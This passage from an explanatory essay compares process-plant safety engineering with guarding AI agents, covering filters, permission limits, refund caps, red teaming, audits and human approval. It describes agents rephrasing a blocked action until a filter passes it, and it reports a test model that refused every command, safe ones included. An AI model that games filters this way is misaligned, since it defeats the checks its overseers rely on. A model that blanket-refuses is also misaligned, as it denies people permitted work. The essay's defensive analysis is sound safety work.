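Unlike a chemical process, an AI agent may look for a way around its safety limits, even without hostile intent, because its task rewards it for finding something that works. Bellay and colleagues describe how an agent can correctly reject an action that breaks a policy, then rephrase essentially the same action several times until one version passes.

Suppose a content filter wrongly passes one in 1,000 phrasings of a forbidden request. For a single attempt, its PFD is 0.001, which would be in the SIL 2 band. If an agent tries 1,000 phrasings and each has an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is

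1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

The agent can then reuse the phrasing that worked. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore poorly predicts how the filter will perform against an agent that keeps trying.

Language models are also less predictable than most plant equipment. A pressure switch that trips at 18.6 bar will normally trip at 18.7 as well. Bellay and colleagues point out that a small change in a model's input can greatly change its output, so a good result with one phrasing is weak evidence that a similar phrasing will work.

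The operators at Bayer also found ways around interlocks that stopped them from doing their work, so the contrast with process plants is only partial. But an agent can try thousands of workarounds in the time a person takes to try one.

Limiting an agent's permissions is probably the best defence. Koelemij argues that an AI system's capability becomes a risk only when someone also gives it authority to act. If the refund agent can refund only the card the customer used, it cannot send money to a stranger's account. This is close to inherently safer design, which Koelemij believes current AI safety methods largely lack.

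Fixed limits outside the model also help, because rewording a request does not change the numbers being compared. If a $600 refund is over the limit, a thousand differently worded requests for it would all fail. The agent might still find something the rule does not cover, such as store credit, but the company can reduce this risk by stopping the agent after a few refusals. With the content filter above, a limit of five attempts would cut the chance of success from 63 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, provided the agent could not reset the count.

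Developers can also search for the gaps first, by having people or other models try to defeat the limits. This adversarial testing, often called red teaming, lets developers close the gaps it finds, but it can't show how many are left. Bloomfield and Rushby say red teaming gives "very low confidence" when nobody understands in detail how the model works.

### How far the comparison goes

Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering for a critical system into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings, decide what it should do, look for hazards and write safety requirements. They check that these requirements address all the hazards, specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the specification. Finally, they set out the whole argument that the system is safe, so that others can challenge it.

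According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed a hazard or handled it badly. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 system involved in two fatal crashes did not adequately address a fault in a single sensor. A $500 limit could be perfectly enforced and still fail in the same way if the people who wrote it never considered store credit.

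The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job because it does not know where customers will use the model and so can't list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby want application developers to list them instead. They also suggest that model developers study a range of representative uses, including everyday ones, since a minor harm can become intolerable when millions of people experience it.

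They warn that applying everyday methods more carefully is not enough to make them adequate for critical systems. An aircraft function, for example, may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 copies running continuously about 340 years. A company therefore needs other grounds for confidence, such as a guard simple enough to analyse fully.

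Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as outsiders to AI development, and they do not report any tests of guards on AI agents. Some of their criticism is out of date because companies can now buy gateways roughly like those they recommended. Their argument about missing hazards still applies to those gateways.

Others doubt that methods for machines suit agents that plan for themselves. Bellay and colleagues compare agents with people, because safety engineers have long accepted that human error is unavoidable and designed the surrounding system to cope with it. They match twelve common causes of human error with similar problems in agents. For example, an overloaded agent may lose track of its safety instructions, much as a tired worker might. They propose research ideas but have not tested whether these would make agents safer.

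Koelemij accepts much of the comparison but thinks methods designed for accidental failures are not enough, because an attacker could also manipulate an AI system.

### Audit instead of approval

A person who takes a minute to approve each refund needs almost 17 hours to approve 1,000. Customers don't have to wait for these approvals if the company instead sets limits beforehand and audits the refunds afterwards. People still make the important decisions, as they do in a process plant, but not while the agent is working.

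This arrangement suits frequent, small payments because the company can calculate the most it could lose before anyone notices a problem. With an effective cap of $5,000 a day, an unnoticed problem costs at most $35,000 after a week and $450,000 after 90 days. The company therefore has to choose the cap and the time between audits together, much as engineers match a trip's test interval to its failure rate.

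Audits can easily come late. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April 2026, but according to Mexico Business News, the company began its review on 23 July, after learning of the incident at OpenAI. By then, the records of the earliest incident had been available for about three months. The company had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July.

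An audit also misses things if it checks only a sample. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 refunds are fraudulent and an auditor checks 50 at random. The auditor has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the 10. The auditor would do better to start with suspicious patterns, such as many refunds just below $500.

Finding a mistake afterwards is not enough when nobody can undo the action. If an agent publishes customers' medical records, an audit can show what happened but can't make the records private again. Finding the mistake afterwards is also not enough when the limits don't cover a harmful action, because nothing then caps the damage.

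A company can require human approval for these cases only. For example, a rule from AWS lets an agent sell shares only if someone has approved the same sale within the past hour. If 30 of the 1,000 refunds are for $500 or more, approving only those takes half an hour instead of 17 hours. The reviewer can also spend longer on each one, which should make the approval more than a formality.

### What the limits cost

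False stops are the most obvious drawback. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of an agent's steps, and a task takes 50 steps, about 40 per cent of tasks will have at least one false stop. Staff may then switch the filter off, as plant operators do with troublesome trips.

A company that measures only how many dangerous requests its filter blocks may not notice that the filter also blocks safe ones. In the test by Taukoor and colleagues, one model that received only the text of the commands refused all of them, and another allowed all of them. The test had 33 unsafe cases and 17 safe ones, so the first model got 33 of 50 decisions right and the second got 17. Neither could tell safe commands from unsafe ones, and the model that refused everything would have made the machine useless.

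Changing a limit also takes time. If a product recall leads to hundreds of valid refunds above $500, customers have to wait while someone reviews the change. Skipping the review may introduce a new gap in the limits. The company could instead approve a higher limit for recalls in advance, with an expiry date and a separate cap on the total. With AWS's running totals, it would also need to time the change carefully, because changing the rules ends open sessions and may interrupt agents mid-task.

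Competition pushes companies towards looser limits. Koelemij expects pressure to give AI systems more authority in hazardous plants when they consistently outperform people, because the savings in energy, staff and lost production are large. AWS, which sells the gateway, presents reliable limits as a reason to give agents more autonomy. Giving them more autonomy can be reasonable, but it may also offset the safety that the limits provide. If the company raises its daily refund cap from $5,000 to $50,000 because the gateway has worked well, the gateway is no more likely to fail, but the agent can lose ten times as much money in a day without breaking any rule.

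The company with the refund agent can raise the agent's limits without asking a regulator, unlike the owner of an American nuclear plant, and it has a reason to do so when a competitor gives faster refunds. The company can at least require someone outside the sales department to approve each increase, and it can record the largest possible loss before and after the change.
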